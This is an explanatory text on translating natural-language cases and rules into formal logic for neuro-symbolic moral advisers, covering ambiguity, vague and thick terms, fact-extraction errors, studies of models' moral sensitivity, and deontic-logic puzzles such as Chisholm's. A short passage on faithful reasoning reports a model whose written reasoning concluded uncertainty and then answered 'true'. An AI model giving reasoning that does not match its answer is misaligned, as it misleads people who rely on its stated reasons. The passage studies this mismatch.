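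A faithful translation preserves whether an argument is valid. For example, the argument "Good carers visit often. He visits often. So he is a good carer" is invalid. If a front end translated the first sentence as "People who visit often are good carers", the argument would become valid, but it would no longer be the one the speaker made. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) calls this silent correction. It also describes an imaginary translator that turns every valid argument into 0 = 0 and every invalid one into 0 = 1. This preserves validity but discards everything else about the argument.

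A care home's guidelines require staff to tell the family about every fall, and to tell the family nothing without the resident's consent. If both are translated as strict rules, they contradict each other when a resident falls and refuses consent. Dropping either rule would make the translation consistent but misrepresent the guidelines.

A translation can be unfaithful even when the verdict is correct. If the front end misreads "I fell again" as "I fell ill again" and therefore produces SeriousRisk, the core reaches the correct verdict, but bases it on an illness the user doesn't have. *Towards a Common Framework* makes the general point that a correct answer does not guarantee equivalence.

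A faithful translation does not guarantee a morally right verdict. Suppose a residential home has the rule "Residents who complain may not have visitors." A faithful translation of this rule will produce unjust verdicts. A front end that quietly softened the rule would produce better ones, but the managers and inspectors reading the formal version would no longer see what the rule was.

**Faithful reasoning.** Researchers also call a model's written reasoning "faithful" when it reflects the computation that actually produced the answer. This is a relation between a model's text and its own workings, whereas fidelity relates a translation to its source. A model might correctly output Request because the message resembles an example in its prompt, then write that it weighed the user's wishes carefully. The reverse also happens. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*,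 describe a problem about "a design by Max" in which DeepSeek-R1 used the predicate Adores, as if Max admired the design instead of creating it. Its written reasoning openly mentioned this interpretation, so the reasoning disclosed the mistranslation without preventing it. (The same reasoning concluded that the answer was uncertain, and the model then answered "true".)

### Same meaning, same verdict, same reasons

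Some systems may not need a translation that preserves meaning in every relevant respect. A weaker standard requires only that the core reach the same verdict as it would from a fully faithful translation. An intermediate standard requires the same verdict for the same reasons, meaning that the same rules apply and any overridden rule loses to the same stronger rule.

The home-care message shows how they differ. A request for confidentiality supports silence (r1), a serious risk supports telling the daughter (r2), and r2 outranks r1. If the front end produces SeriousRisk but drops Request, only r2 applies, and the core derives O(Tell), just as it would from both atoms. But the proof lacks the conflict between two duties that the correct proof includes. The user would read something like "You have fallen twice, so I have to tell your daughter", with no sign that they had asked for confidentiality.

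Adding a predicate Repeat to the schema, for any fall after the first in a week, would separate the standard of same reasons from the standard of same meaning. No rule uses Repeat yet.

| Atoms the front end produces | Same meaning | Same verdict | Same verdict for the same reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request, SeriousRisk, Repeat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Request, SeriousRisk | No | Yes | Yes |
| SeriousRisk, Repeat | No | Yes | No |
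| Request, Repeat | No | No | No |

For a moral adviser, a faithful translation must preserve at least the verdict and the reasons for it. People ask for moral advice partly to learn the reasons for and against an action, and they can't dispute a trade-off they don't know about. An overridden request can also leave the assistant with an obligation to the person who made it. The assistant might have to warn the user before contacting the daughter, or let them tell her first. The symbolic core can't derive such obligations if it never received the request.

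A translation that gets only the verdict right can also fail when the ranking changes. Suppose the family and the care service decide that a competent adult's request should come first, and reverse the ranking so that r1 outranks r2. The core would now derive a duty of silence from both atoms, but would still derive a duty to tell if Request were missing. Omitting Request therefore gives the wrong verdict under the new ranking, although the message and the front end haven't changed. Keeping the reasons protects against changes in ranking, but not against new rules. If someone later adds a rule that a repeated fall requires a call to the doctor, the missing Repeat starts to matter. A system that stores its translations for later use therefore has good reason to aim for the same meaning.

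Preserving the verdict may be enough for a system that only allows or blocks actions, such as the Guard in GRACE. Two translations that always lead to the same verdict are interchangeable for this purpose. The designers might even accept some wrong verdicts if they are all unnecessary blocks. But blocking isn't always the cautious choice, since blocking the report in the therapy example could leave the patient without help. And if someone appeals a block, the people hearing the appeal will want the reasons for it.

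### Hard cases

#### An ambiguous rule

Consider a hospital rule: "You may not share every record." It has at least two natural readings, and a hasty writer might intend a third:

- ¬P(∀x (Record(x) → Share(x))): nobody may share the complete set.
- ∃x (Record(x) ∧ ¬P(Share(x))): at least one record is off limits.
- ∀x (Record(x) → ¬P(Share(x))): every record is off limits.

Suppose there are three records and a nurse wants to send two of them to a specialist. If the rule protects only the complete set, it does not stop the nurse. If at least one record is off limits, the answer depends on which two the nurse sends. If every record is off limits, the nurse may send neither. (In a different setting the sentence could also be a prediction that you might not get round to sharing them all, but a rulebook makes that reading very unlikely.)

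It is debatable whether the total ban is an admissible reading, because most people who meant it would write "any record". What counts as admissible is somewhat fuzzy, even for trained people working on fairly simple sentences. Brunello and colleagues audited two datasets that pair English sentences with formulas, and marked a sentence as ambiguous if it had several defensible, non-equivalent formalizations in a fixed vocabulary. They marked 17.8% of the items they checked from FOLIO and 51% of those from MALLS as ambiguous. Before discussion, the two annotators disagreed about whether an item was ambiguous in 10.2% and 13% of cases, respectively.

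Some of the patterns they list are common in moral rules. "X if P" can mean that P is sufficient for X, or that P is both sufficient and necessary. Most people would take the "if" in "Staff may tell the family if the resident consents" to mean "only if", but a core with a formula that makes consent merely sufficient would have no rule against telling the family without it.

A front end that picks one admissible reading without asking has produced a faithful translation, but the hospital may have meant something else, so it is safer to ask. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, built a system that asks such questions about statements describing software. They note that people use "x is positive" for both x > 0 and x ≥ 0, and they count both formulas as faithful. When two likely formulas remain, their system looks for a concrete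 case where the formulas differ, such as x = 0 in this example, and asks the user about it. For the hospital rule, one could ask whether a nurse may send two records out of three, which a person can answer without knowing formal logic.

#### A vague word

"Serious" is a different problem because it has no short list of readings to choose from. Two falls in a week are probably a serious risk for a frail person of 85, and one stumble on a rug probably isn't. Competent speakers could call a range of cases in between either serious or not serious. One could treat every reasonable cutoff as an admissible reading. SeriousRisk would then be clearly right if the case passes all the cutoffs, clearly wrong if it passes none, and open if it passes only some.

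In an open case, the meaning of the word doesn't settle which atom to produce, so neither choice is unfaithful. The choice still matters, because in a defeasible core like the home-care one, leaving out SeriousRisk has the same effect as denying it. A core that can mark a fact as unknown, like the engine in LLM-COGNICA, could represent the situation more accurately.

Designers can also remove the vagueness by defining SeriousRisk as, for instance, "two or more falls in seven days". This makes the front end's task easier to check, but it also changes the rule. A person who has fallen once, from the top of the stairs, no longer counts, although whoever wrote "serious" would surely have included them. The atom may then be faithful to a definition that isn't faithful to the original rule.

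#### Something implied but unsaid

The message about the falls never mentions a risk, so the front end has to infer it. Someone could object that a translator should translate what people say and leave inference to the core.

Background assumptions offer one way to do that. If the schema had a predicate for two falls in a week, and the core had a rule that an older person who falls that often is at serious risk, the front end would only need to report the falls. The core would derive the risk, and that step would appear in the proof, where a doctor could dispute it. Without such a rule, the front end must infer the risk itself, and the proof will begin with SeriousRisk as a bare fact. Brunello and colleagues note in their survey that a formula can be faithful relative to one background theory and inadequate relative to another. Here, the atoms for the falls would be enough if the core had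 the rule, but would otherwise leave out the danger.

No schema will have rules for everything people leave unsaid, so some inference in the front end seems unavoidable. A reasonable limit is to allow only inferences that a competent reader who shares the stated background would accept from the text. Inferring the risk passes this test, but COMET's guess that someone who killed a bear was defending themselves does not, because the phrase fits a hunting trip equally well.

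A front end also has to recognize when the text and the background leave a question open. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested this in mathematics in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*. They judge a formal statement's faithfulness against explicitly stated interpretations and assumptions, and they built a companion set of 146 items without that context. The model Astra recognized only 28.2% of the undecidable items as undecidable. Mathematical texts differ from messages about falls, but a model that fills gaps without noticing them would be bad at identifying what a worried parent left out.

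#### A word that describes and evaluates

Suppose the older person writes, "The night nurse is cruel." The sentence describes how the nurse behaves and also condemns it. Following Bernard Williams, philosophers call words like "cruel", "brave" and "treacherous" thick ethical terms. Thin terms, such as "wrong", evaluate but describe very little. Philosophers disagree about whether one can separate a thick term's description from its evaluation.

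R. M. Hare thought that the descriptive meaning of "cruel", roughly that someone knowingly causes suffering, can be separated from the negative evaluation attached to it. On this view, two people could agree completely about what the nurse did and disagree only about whether to condemn it. The view is attractive because it explains how people with different values can discuss the same facts, and how someone can understand the word "blasphemous" without thinking blasphemy is wrong.

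John McDowell argued against separating the descriptive part of a thick term from the evaluative part. If the descriptive part stood on its own, someone with no grasp of why people condemn cruelty could learn to identify cruel acts by their neutral features. McDowell doubted that this is generally possible, because the acts that fall under a thick term may have nothing in common except in light of the evaluation. Hilary Putnam pointed out that surgeons before anesthesia caused terrible pain but were not usually cruel, and that someone can be very cruel without causing any obvious pain. A defender of separation can add conditions, such as that the suffering serves no good purpose, but "good purpose" is evaluative, so the description is still not neutral. The defender can reply that a neutral description might exist even if it is too complicated to write down.

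Hare's view suggests that the front end could produce descriptive atoms such as CausesSuffering and Knowingly, and a rule in the core could turn them into a condemnation. Anyone who disagreed with the condemnation could find the rule and change it. If McDowell is right, no list of such atoms will keep matching the word "cruel" in new cases. In the terms of *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, a purely descriptive schema would be inadequate for sentences about cruelty. The schema would need Cruel as an atom, and the front end would need something like moral understanding to apply it. The core's proof would then start from a moral judgment the language model had already made, much as W.D. relied on its user to judge how badly an action violated a duty.

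Thick terms are a practical problem for designers whichever side of the dispute is right. A schema can't include a neutral description that is too complicated to write down, so Hare's defenders and McDowell's might build the same schema, with Cruel as an atom. The designers could at least require the front end to list the descriptive facts that support each use of the term, so that a reader can see whether "cruel" was applied to a slap or to something trivial, such as serving tea late.

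A faithful translation also records whose judgment an atom expresses. The older person called the nurse cruel, but that may not be true. Producing Cruel(nurse) would turn the accusation into an established fact, while producing only "the nurse came late" would drop it. A faithful translation would record that the user considers the nurse cruel, which requires a schema that can represent beliefs as well as facts.

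## Turning a description of a case into moral facts

To translate a case, a front end has to decide which of the schema's predicates apply to it, using the predicates' glosses as a guide.

Designers can ask the language model to list the atoms that hold, or ask it about each predicate in the schema. With a list, a missing atom is ambiguous, because the model may have checked SeriousRisk and rejected it, or never checked it. Asking about each predicate removes this ambiguity because the model has to answer each time, but it might also lead the model to report atoms that the case doesn't support.

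Designers also have to choose a format for the answers. Yes or no works for the predicate Request, but other predicates come in degrees, so the model might give a sum of money or pick a point on a scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". If the core accepts only true or false, someone has to choose a cutoff on that scale.

### Facts the text leaves out

No message covers everything in a schema. A program that treats every fact it lacks as false makes a closed-world assumption. This works well for a train timetable because timetables are meant to be complete. If no 9:15 train is listed, there isn't one. People who write to a home-care assistant don't intend their messages to be complete, so a fact they leave out may still be true.

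Suppose the older person writes only, "Please don't tell my daughter I fell." The front end correctly produces Request. It can't reliably tell whether SeriousRisk holds, since the fall could have been a stumble or a broken hip, so it produces nothing else. Under a closed-world assumption, the core treats the missing SeriousRisk atom as false and derives a duty of silence, even though the message didn't rule out a serious risk.

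A core that accepts a third value, "unknown", as LLM-COGNICA's engine does, avoids this. It can work out the verdict for each way of filling the gap:

| Request | SeriousRisk | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| True | Unknown | Tell the daughter if the risk is serious; keep quiet if it isn't |
| Unknown | True | Tell the daughter |
| False | Unknown | Tell the daughter if the risk is serious; no duty either way if it isn't |

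In the second row, the verdict is the same whether or not the user asked for confidentiality, so the assistant doesn't need to ask. Asking only about gaps that would change the verdict keeps the number of questions down. Ten unknown atoms can be filled in 1,024 ways, which a small core can check quickly, but a large schema would need a more efficient method.

The third value, unknown, helps only if the front end uses it well. If the model reads "I'm fine" and marks SeriousRisk as false, the core has no unknown value to trigger a follow-up question. If the model marks everything as unknown unless the user stated it explicitly, the assistant will pester people with questions they have practically answered.

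### Predicting human judgments from extracted features

In *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment* (2024), Joe Kwon, Josh Tenenbaum and Sydney Levine built such a front end and measured how well it worked. They wanted to predict people's moral judgments, so the cores they used were models of moral psychology instead of rules about what one ought to do.

They tested their systems on MoralExceptQA, a set of 148 scenarios in which someone may be breaking a rule. In one, a person who is about to throw up skips the line for a bathroom. In another, a child cannonballs into a pool to escape a bee, although the camp has banned cannonballs to keep splashes off a nearby art tent. In a third, a stranger pays a man called Hank to break his neighbor's windows. For each scenario, the dataset records how many people found the action acceptable.

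The researchers compared three pipelines, all of which used GPT-4 to assign the values:

1. GPT-4 read all the scenarios of one type, listed the features that mattered and chose a format for each. It then assigned values to each scenario in a separate chat. A linear regression learned to predict human judgments from those values.
2. The features came from published psychology studies. GPT-4 assigned the values, and a regression again made the predictions.
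3. The features came from the same studies, but the values went into the studies' own cognitive models.

In the first pipeline, GPT-4 could answer "n/a" if a feature was unknown or did not apply. The first two pipelines replaced "n/a" with the feature's average value. That is reasonable for predicting a crowd's opinion, but a moral adviser that did the same would assign an average risk to a user whose risk was unknown, and it would not distinguish features that were unknown from those that did not apply.

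The cognitive model for the property scenarios is a single equation:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(offer − β·comp)))

Here p is the predicted acceptability, "offer" is what the stranger pays Hank, and "comp" is the cost of repairing the damage. The parameter β sets how heavily the damage counts against the money, and γ sets how sharply judgments change. If β were 2 and the repairs cost $300, an offer of $600 would give p = 0.5, and a larger offer would raise p. The core for cutting in line was a SEP-net, a network that represents context-dependent preferences. Nobody had a cognitive model for the pool, so the third pipeline used a regression.

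The results, with F1 as a combined measure of false alarms and misses (higher is better), were:

| System | F1 | Accuracy | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT with prompts based on moral theory | 64.5 | 66.1% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4 alone | 83.2 | 84.3% | 0.29 |
| Pipeline 1 | 83.6 | 83.3% | 0.10 |
| Pipeline 2 | 84.3 | 84.1% | 0.10 |
| Pipeline 3 | 84.3 | 84.1% | 0.11 |
| Feature values from people, with the cognitive models | 88.3 | 88.1% | 0.08 |

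The pipelines beat the previous best system by about 20 points of F1, but that system used the older InstructGPT. GPT-4 alone roughly tied with them on F1 and accuracy. The pipelines' advantage over GPT-4 alone was in mean error, the average gap between predicted and actual acceptability. That advantage may come partly from the regressions, which learned from human judgments, while GPT-4 alone did not.

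In the last row, replacing GPT-4's values with people's raised F1 by about four points, even though GPT-4's values were often closer to the truth. People overestimated the cost of repairing the damage, while GPT-4 estimated it well. The cognitive models were built around human estimates, so the more accurate values gave worse predictions, and the gain in F1 is not a reliable measure of extraction error. A moral adviser should still use the true repair cost.

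A second experiment tested universalization, the question "What if everyone felt free to do that?" In the scenario, one person's use of a powerful fishing hook does little harm, but the fish will die out if too many people use one. The cognitive model compares the outcome if nobody used the hook with the outcome if everyone interested did, and predicts lower acceptability for greater losses. With values supplied by GPT-4, this model classified every case correctly, with a mean error of 0.13. GPT-4 alone got half the cases right, with a mean error of 0.44. This is much better evidence for the split than the first experiment, though it comes from variations on one story and a language model that is now old.

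#### Do the named features matter to the model?

A language model could list sensible features that don't affect its own judgments. The 2023 workshop version of *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment* tested for this by varying the feature values in the scenarios and asking the model directly whether the action was acceptable. For example, if a model lists a threat to Hank's son as important, its judgment should change when the threat is absent. The researchers report that the features affected the model's answers. This supports the choice of features, but a model whose judgments depend on threats could still miss one in a long message.

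Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have since developed a more general form of this test. Their pipeline finds unexpected behaviors in a model, proposes explanations and edits prompts to see whether the behavior changes as each explanation predicts. The researchers evaluate these predictions rather than assuming the explanations are true, because a language model writes the explanations and many probably omit details or are partly wrong.

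### Five kinds of factual error

Suppose the home-care assistant has a larger schema, which covers money, and reads this message:

> My son took $200 from my purse on Friday. I'd said he could have $20. He promised to pay it back.

The front end could go wrong in at least five ways:

| Error | What the front end does | Effect on the case |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves out the permission to take $20 | The son seems to have had no permission at all |
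| Invention | Adds Lied(son, user) | The son is guilty of a lie that nobody mentioned |
| Wrong person or role | Writes Promised(user, son) | The user owes the son money |
| Wrong degree | Writes Took(son, user, 20) | The son took only what he was allowed |
| Verdict as fact | Adds Unjustified(taking) | The moral question is settled before the core starts |

Reducing omissions can easily increase inventions, and vice versa. For example, a front end told to report only what is explicit will invent fewer facts but omit more. Inventions are easier to catch than omissions, because a reviewer can check which words support each atom in the output but has nothing to check when an atom is missing.

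Encoding a verdict as a fact defeats the purpose of having a symbolic core. Suppose the core has the rule Unjustified(x) ⇒ Wrong(x), and the language model supplies Unjustified(taking). The core validly derives that the son acted wrongly, but the language model has already made the whole moral judgment, and someone who disagrees won't find the reason for it in the rules.

The schema makes this error more likely by including the predicate Unjustified. Its designers could replace it with more specific predicates, such as whether the son exceeded his permission or faced an emergency, and let the core derive the conclusion. They can't always do this, for example with thick terms like "cruel". Foreseeable, in GRACE's therapy example, is a borderline case, since what a person should have foreseen is partly a moral question.

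### Why type checks miss these errors

A type check tests whether a value is of the right kind, such as a date or a number. It would reject Took(son, user, Friday), because Friday isn't an amount. But it would accept all the mistaken atoms in the table, because $20 and $200 are both amounts and the user and the son are both people. It would also miss an omitted fact, because there is no atom to check.

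*Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a working prototype. The chatbot advises people who have been in close contact with someone infected with Covid-19. A rule engine runs a formal version of an 11-page Danish government guideline and chooses the next question. The user can pick a listed answer or reply freely, and a language component converts each free reply into one of the permitted answers. When one user answers "Do you live with the infected?" with "No way, it is my neighbor", the component records "No".

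The system checks that every value has the right type before it reaches the engine. If the language component had recorded "Yes", the value would have passed, because "Yes" is a permitted answer. The engine would then have followed every rule and given the user advice meant for someone who lives with an infected person. Chalkidis and colleagues call this kind of error the main remaining risk. The language component also gives no confidence score, so the system can't reject doubtful interpretations.

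Their remedies all involve the user. The chatbot asks for clarification when it can't extract an answer. If a reply also seems to answer a later question, the chatbot asks the user to confirm that answer before sending it to the engine. The chatbot displays its interpretation below each reply, with a pencil icon for correcting it. Unanswered questions remain pending, so the engine doesn't treat silence as "no". The researchers have not yet measured how often the interpretations are wrong, but they plan to test the chatbot on synthetic cases that experienced case workers have reviewed.

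These remedies suit facts that the user knows best, such as who lives in their home. They would work less well for SeriousRisk, because some users write "I'm fine" when they are at risk. They would hardly work at all for Unjustified, because a son who took the money would probably change that atom whether or not it was right.

### Which details models notice

Most tests of moral judgment make extraction easy. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers that evaluate language models' moral competence. Almost all used scenarios in which someone had already selected the morally relevant details. Only one made a model find those details in a raw stream of information, and three tested whether models recognize that they need more information.

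Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested what happens without this help. They had six models and members of the public analyze 12 published scenarios, then 12 new ones with irrelevant details and little morally loaded language. In each experiment, almost 600 people judged the answers by comparing them in pairs. On the published scenarios, four of the six models were better than the public at identifying the relevant features. On the new scenarios, none was better and three were worse. Professional philosophers did no better than the public.

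The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the models because the researchers used the best human answer to each scenario. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also long outdated. One of them, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was better than the public at spotting missing information in the new scenarios but worse at identifying relevant features, so a model can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other.

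Newer models appear to handle irrelevant details better. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, generated 1,000 moral cases and had eight models list the relevant features of each. They then added emotional stories, irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories, and compared the new lists with the originals using text embeddings. Average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across models, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. These additions often changed how many features a model listed, but the researchers interpret this as mostly a change of format.

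That interpretation may be right, but the measure could easily miss omissions that matter to a symbolic core. It finds the closest match for each feature and averages the scores. Suppose nine of ten features match at 0.85 and the tenth is missing from the noisy list, so its closest match scores only 0.60. The average is still 0.825, even if the missing feature decides the verdict. The researchers also pooled three responses per case, which would hide the fact that a model mentions a feature only some of the time. They acknowledge that stable lists are not necessarily good, since a model that gave the same generic list every time would get a perfect score.

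The wording of the request also makes a large difference to which considerations a model reports. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) used 100 dilemmas for which philosophers had written rubrics, lists of points that a good analysis should cover. Three frontier models covered 68% to 72% of the philosophers' points when they wrote open-ended analyses, and 84% to 89% when they wrote rubrics themselves. The models evidently recognized many considerations that they didn't mention in an ordinary answer. This favors a front end that asks the model about each predicate over one that lets the model choose what to mention.

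The higher figures deserve some caution. A small model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, covered 86% of the points, more than the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Small models may contain more moral knowledge than their answers suggest, or the scoring model may have accepted rather generic points as matches. The models' rubrics also contained many considerations that the philosophers' rubrics lacked. Zhu and Lazar see these mostly as real insights, but a front end that adds its own considerations risks inventing facts. It is also easier to recognize that consent matters in a dilemma than to determine whether a particular person consented.

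### Misreading a case or judging it differently

A model's verdict can change because the model has misread the facts, which is an extraction error, or because it weighs the same facts differently. Most studies measure only the verdict, which doesn't show which of the two happened.

A model's mistake is clearest when irrelevant material changes its moral verdict. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested models from four families by placing short stories or pictures before moral questions. The 60 distractors included stories about a foul smell and a pleasant picnic. In clear-cut cases, the unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, over 30 percentage points less likely to choose the moral action. GPT-4.1 was largely unaffected on two of the three benchmarks. The result doesn't show whether the small model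 lost track of the facts or judged them more harshly.

A change in relevant details is harder to interpret. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages. They then stressed the benefits of breaking a moral rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or made the hostages the user's family. Most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. The 132 people they surveyed also shifted, by about 12 points for family, 11 for suffering and 8 for benefits. Many people think one may do more for one's family than for strangers, so a model that shifts in this way may have read the case correctly.

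The language of a case also affects how models judge it. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 open-weight models in six languages. On dilemmas with judgments collected from speakers of each language, the models' average F1 was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Translation can't explain this gap, because the dilemmas already existed in all six languages. The models may understand Hindi less well, or they may understand it and disagree with Hindi speakers. Farid and colleagues also found that one of the better models reasoned mainly in utilitarian terms in every language except Hindi, where scores were lowest. The similarity across the other five languages makes it less likely that the model adopts a different morality for each language.

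A front end with a fixed schema would let researchers separate the two explanations by comparing atoms instead of verdicts. Adding a foul smell or translating the case into Hindi should leave the atoms unchanged. Making the hostages the user's family should add an atom for the relationship, and the rules would determine whether it matters. Since the same atoms always yield the same verdict, irrelevant wording can affect the result only by changing the atoms. Vague predicates are the most susceptible to this. For instance, a model might set a lower threshold for SeriousRisk after reading a gloomy story, and the core would receive this change in judgment as a change in the facts.

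## Turning moral rules into logic

A core also needs rules, which are harder to translate than facts. A fact usually becomes a single atom, so the translator only has to decide whether the atom is true. A rule links several atoms in a way that depends on words such as "must", "may", "unless" and "even if", and the target logic may have no good equivalent for those words.

Suppose a care home has the rule "Staff must not call the family unless the resident consents." A translator could write ¬Consent → O(¬Call). This forbids calls without consent, but leaves open whether staff may call with consent. Most readers would take the rule to allow a call in that case, so a faithful translation also needs Consent → P(Call). Writing Consent → O(Call) instead would require staff to call whenever the resident consents.

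How to translate "even if" depends on the logic. An example is the rule "Staff must report abuse even if the resident objects." With strict rules, Abuse → O(Report) already covers cases where the resident objects, so the translator can ignore the last five words. With defeasible rules, a separate rule about respecting objections could defeat the duty to report, so the translator has to rank the reporting rule above it.

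### Duties in the logic KD

KD is the best-known deontic logic and takes its name from two axioms:

- K: O(A → B) → (O(A) → O(B))
- D: O(A) → P(A)

Under axiom K, if it is obligatory that A implies B, and A is obligatory, then B is obligatory too. Axiom D makes whatever is obligatory permitted, which is equivalent to ruling out directly conflicting duties, ¬(O(A) ∧ O(¬A)). KD also counts every logical truth as obligatory, which sounds strange but causes no problems here.

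In an ideal situation, everyone does everything they ought to do. O(A) means that A holds in all ideal situations, and P(A) means that it holds in at least one. D guarantees that there is at least one ideal situation.

Many moral rules say what people should do after they have done something wrong, such as apologize to a friend they have hurt or pay for something they have broken. Philosophers call these contrary-to-duty obligations. They are hard to express in terms of ideal situations, because nobody does anything wrong in an ideal situation.

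### Chisholm's puzzle

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed how hard such obligations are to formalize. His puzzle has four sentences:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbors.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones doesn't go.

All four could easily be true together, and none of them follows from the others. With g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming", the most natural translation into KD is:

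1. O(g)
2. O(g → t)
3. ¬g → O(¬t)
4. ¬g

The first two formulas entail O(t) by axiom K, so Jones ought to tell his neighbors he is coming. The last two entail O(¬t), so he ought not to tell them. Axiom D rules out having both duties, so the four formulas contradict each other. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a core that held these formulas could prove that Jones has every duty it can express, including a duty to harm his neighbors.

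The second and third formulas put O in different places, so a translator might try moving it:

| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O(¬t) | The formulas contradict each other |
| g → O(t) | ¬g → O(¬t) | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| g → O(t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | Both of these things happen |

The formula g → O(t) follows from ¬g because a conditional with "→" is true whenever its condition is false. For the same reason, ¬g entails g → O(¬t), the opposite instruction. The formula O(¬g → ¬t) has a similar defect. If Jones goes in every ideal situation, then ¬g is false in all of them, so ¬g → ¬t and ¬g → t are both true in all of them.

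In English, the fact that Jones is staying at home doesn't settle whether he should announce a visit. If his neighbors love surprises, sentence 2 would be false while g → O(t) remained true, so the two aren't equivalent. The same kind of mismatch rules out O(¬g → ¬t). None of the four renderings is faithful, and a more capable language model could not find a better one by moving O, because the problem is in the logic itself.

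Giving up axiom D doesn't help much. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains, the original formulas would still entail both O(t) and O(¬t), which together make everything obligatory in any logic of this family. The formulas also entail a single duty to go and not tell. The encyclopedia illustrates how odd this is with a duty to keep a promise and apologize for breaking it. One could also deny that the four English sentences are consistent, but the only reason to doubt it seems to be the puzzle itself.

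KD is still often called "standard deontic logic". The chapter *Deontic Logic* considers this name a misnomer, because critics attacked the system for being unable to handle contrary-to-duty obligations and logicians have developed new standards to replace it.

### Conditional obligation

One popular replacement is a two-place operator, O(b/a), which means that b is obligatory given a. It is not built from O and →, so it doesn't have their problems. A common way to interpret it is to rank situations from best to worst. O(b/a) is then true if b holds in the best of the situations where a holds.

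Chisholm's sentences become O(g/⊤), O(t/g), O(¬t/¬g) and ¬g, where ⊤ is a statement that is always true. The following ranking makes the three obligations true:

| Rank | Situation |
|---|---|
| Best | Jones goes and tells them |
| Second | Jones stays at home and doesn't tell them |
| Third | Jones stays at home but tells them he is coming |
| Worst | Jones goes without telling them |

The best situation overall is one where he goes, and the best situation where he goes is one where he tells them. The best situation where he stays at home is one where he doesn't tell them. There is no contradiction, even though he does in fact stay at home.

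None of the sentences is redundant either. Swapping the second and third situations in the ranking would make only sentence 3 false. If going unannounced were best, only sentence 2 would be false, and if staying home in silence were best, only sentence 1 would be false. Sentence 4 describes what Jones does, which no ranking determines.

This represents the rules faithfully, but a core also has to give Jones a verdict. He ought not to tell his neighbors given that he doesn't go, so the core needs a test for when it can drop the condition and conclude simply that he ought not to tell them. In a system that the logicians Carmo and Jones proposed in 2002, a firm decision not to go is enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes duties too easy to escape, because someone who has decided to break a promise can still change their mind and keep it. Others require that the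 condition be settled, so that nothing Jones does now could change it.

On this stricter view, the front end must supply a fact that the original text leaves out. "Jones doesn't go" could mean that he is at home and still has time to go, or that the last bus has left and he can't. In the first case he should still go and tell them he is coming. In the second he should not tell them he is coming.

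### Broken duties and defeated duties

Defeasible deontic logic takes a different approach, combining deontic operators with the defeasible rules and rankings used in the home-care example. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, give its rules the form

r: a₁, …, aₙ ⇒ c

where r is the rule's name, a₁ to aₙ are its conditions and c is its conclusion. Each condition and conclusion is an atom or a negated atom, with or without one of the operators O, F and P. The ranking is called the superiority relation. To prove a conclusion, the core needs an applicable rule that supports it. It must then deal with every opposing rule, by showing either that the rule doesn't apply or that a stronger applicable rule defeats it.

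Chisholm's sentences fit this format easily:

- c1: ⇒ O(g)
- c2: g ⇒ O(t)
- c3: ¬g ⇒ O(¬t)
- Fact: ¬g

The first rule has no conditions, so it always applies. The second doesn't apply, because Jones isn't going and a duty to go doesn't count as going. The third applies because he isn't going. The core derives O(g) and O(¬t), which don't conflict, and O(g) and ¬g together show that Jones has broken a duty. A user who saw both duties might still wonder how to obey them, so an explanation would have to add that O(g) is the duty he failed to fulfill and O(¬t) is about what he should do now.

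The translator still has to distinguish a broken duty from a defeated one, and English uses "if" for both. Suppose the home-care assistant has three instructions:

- Keep the user's secrets.
- If there is a serious risk, tell the daughter.
- If you have revealed a secret carelessly, apologize.

The second instruction is an exception that, when it applies, defeats the duty of secrecy, so the assistant does nothing wrong by telling the daughter. The third is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only because the assistant has broken the duty of secrecy, and that duty remains in force. A translator that confused the two could excuse a careless disclosure as another exception, or make the assistant apologize for rightly disclosing a serious risk.

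### Permission to do one thing or another

Permissions raise a smaller problem. Suppose the older person writes, "You may call my daughter or my doctor." Most people would conclude that the assistant may call the daughter and that it may call the doctor. The obvious translation is P(Daughter ∨ Doctor), but in KD this means only that at least one of the calls is permitted, so it is compatible with a ban on calling the daughter. This is the puzzle of free-choice permission, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* lists among the challenges to standard deontic logic.

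Fixing this with an axiom that P(A ∨ B) entails both P(A) and P(B) would turn permission to call the daughter into permission to call a journalist, because KD already has the theorem that P(A) entails P(A ∨ B) for any B.

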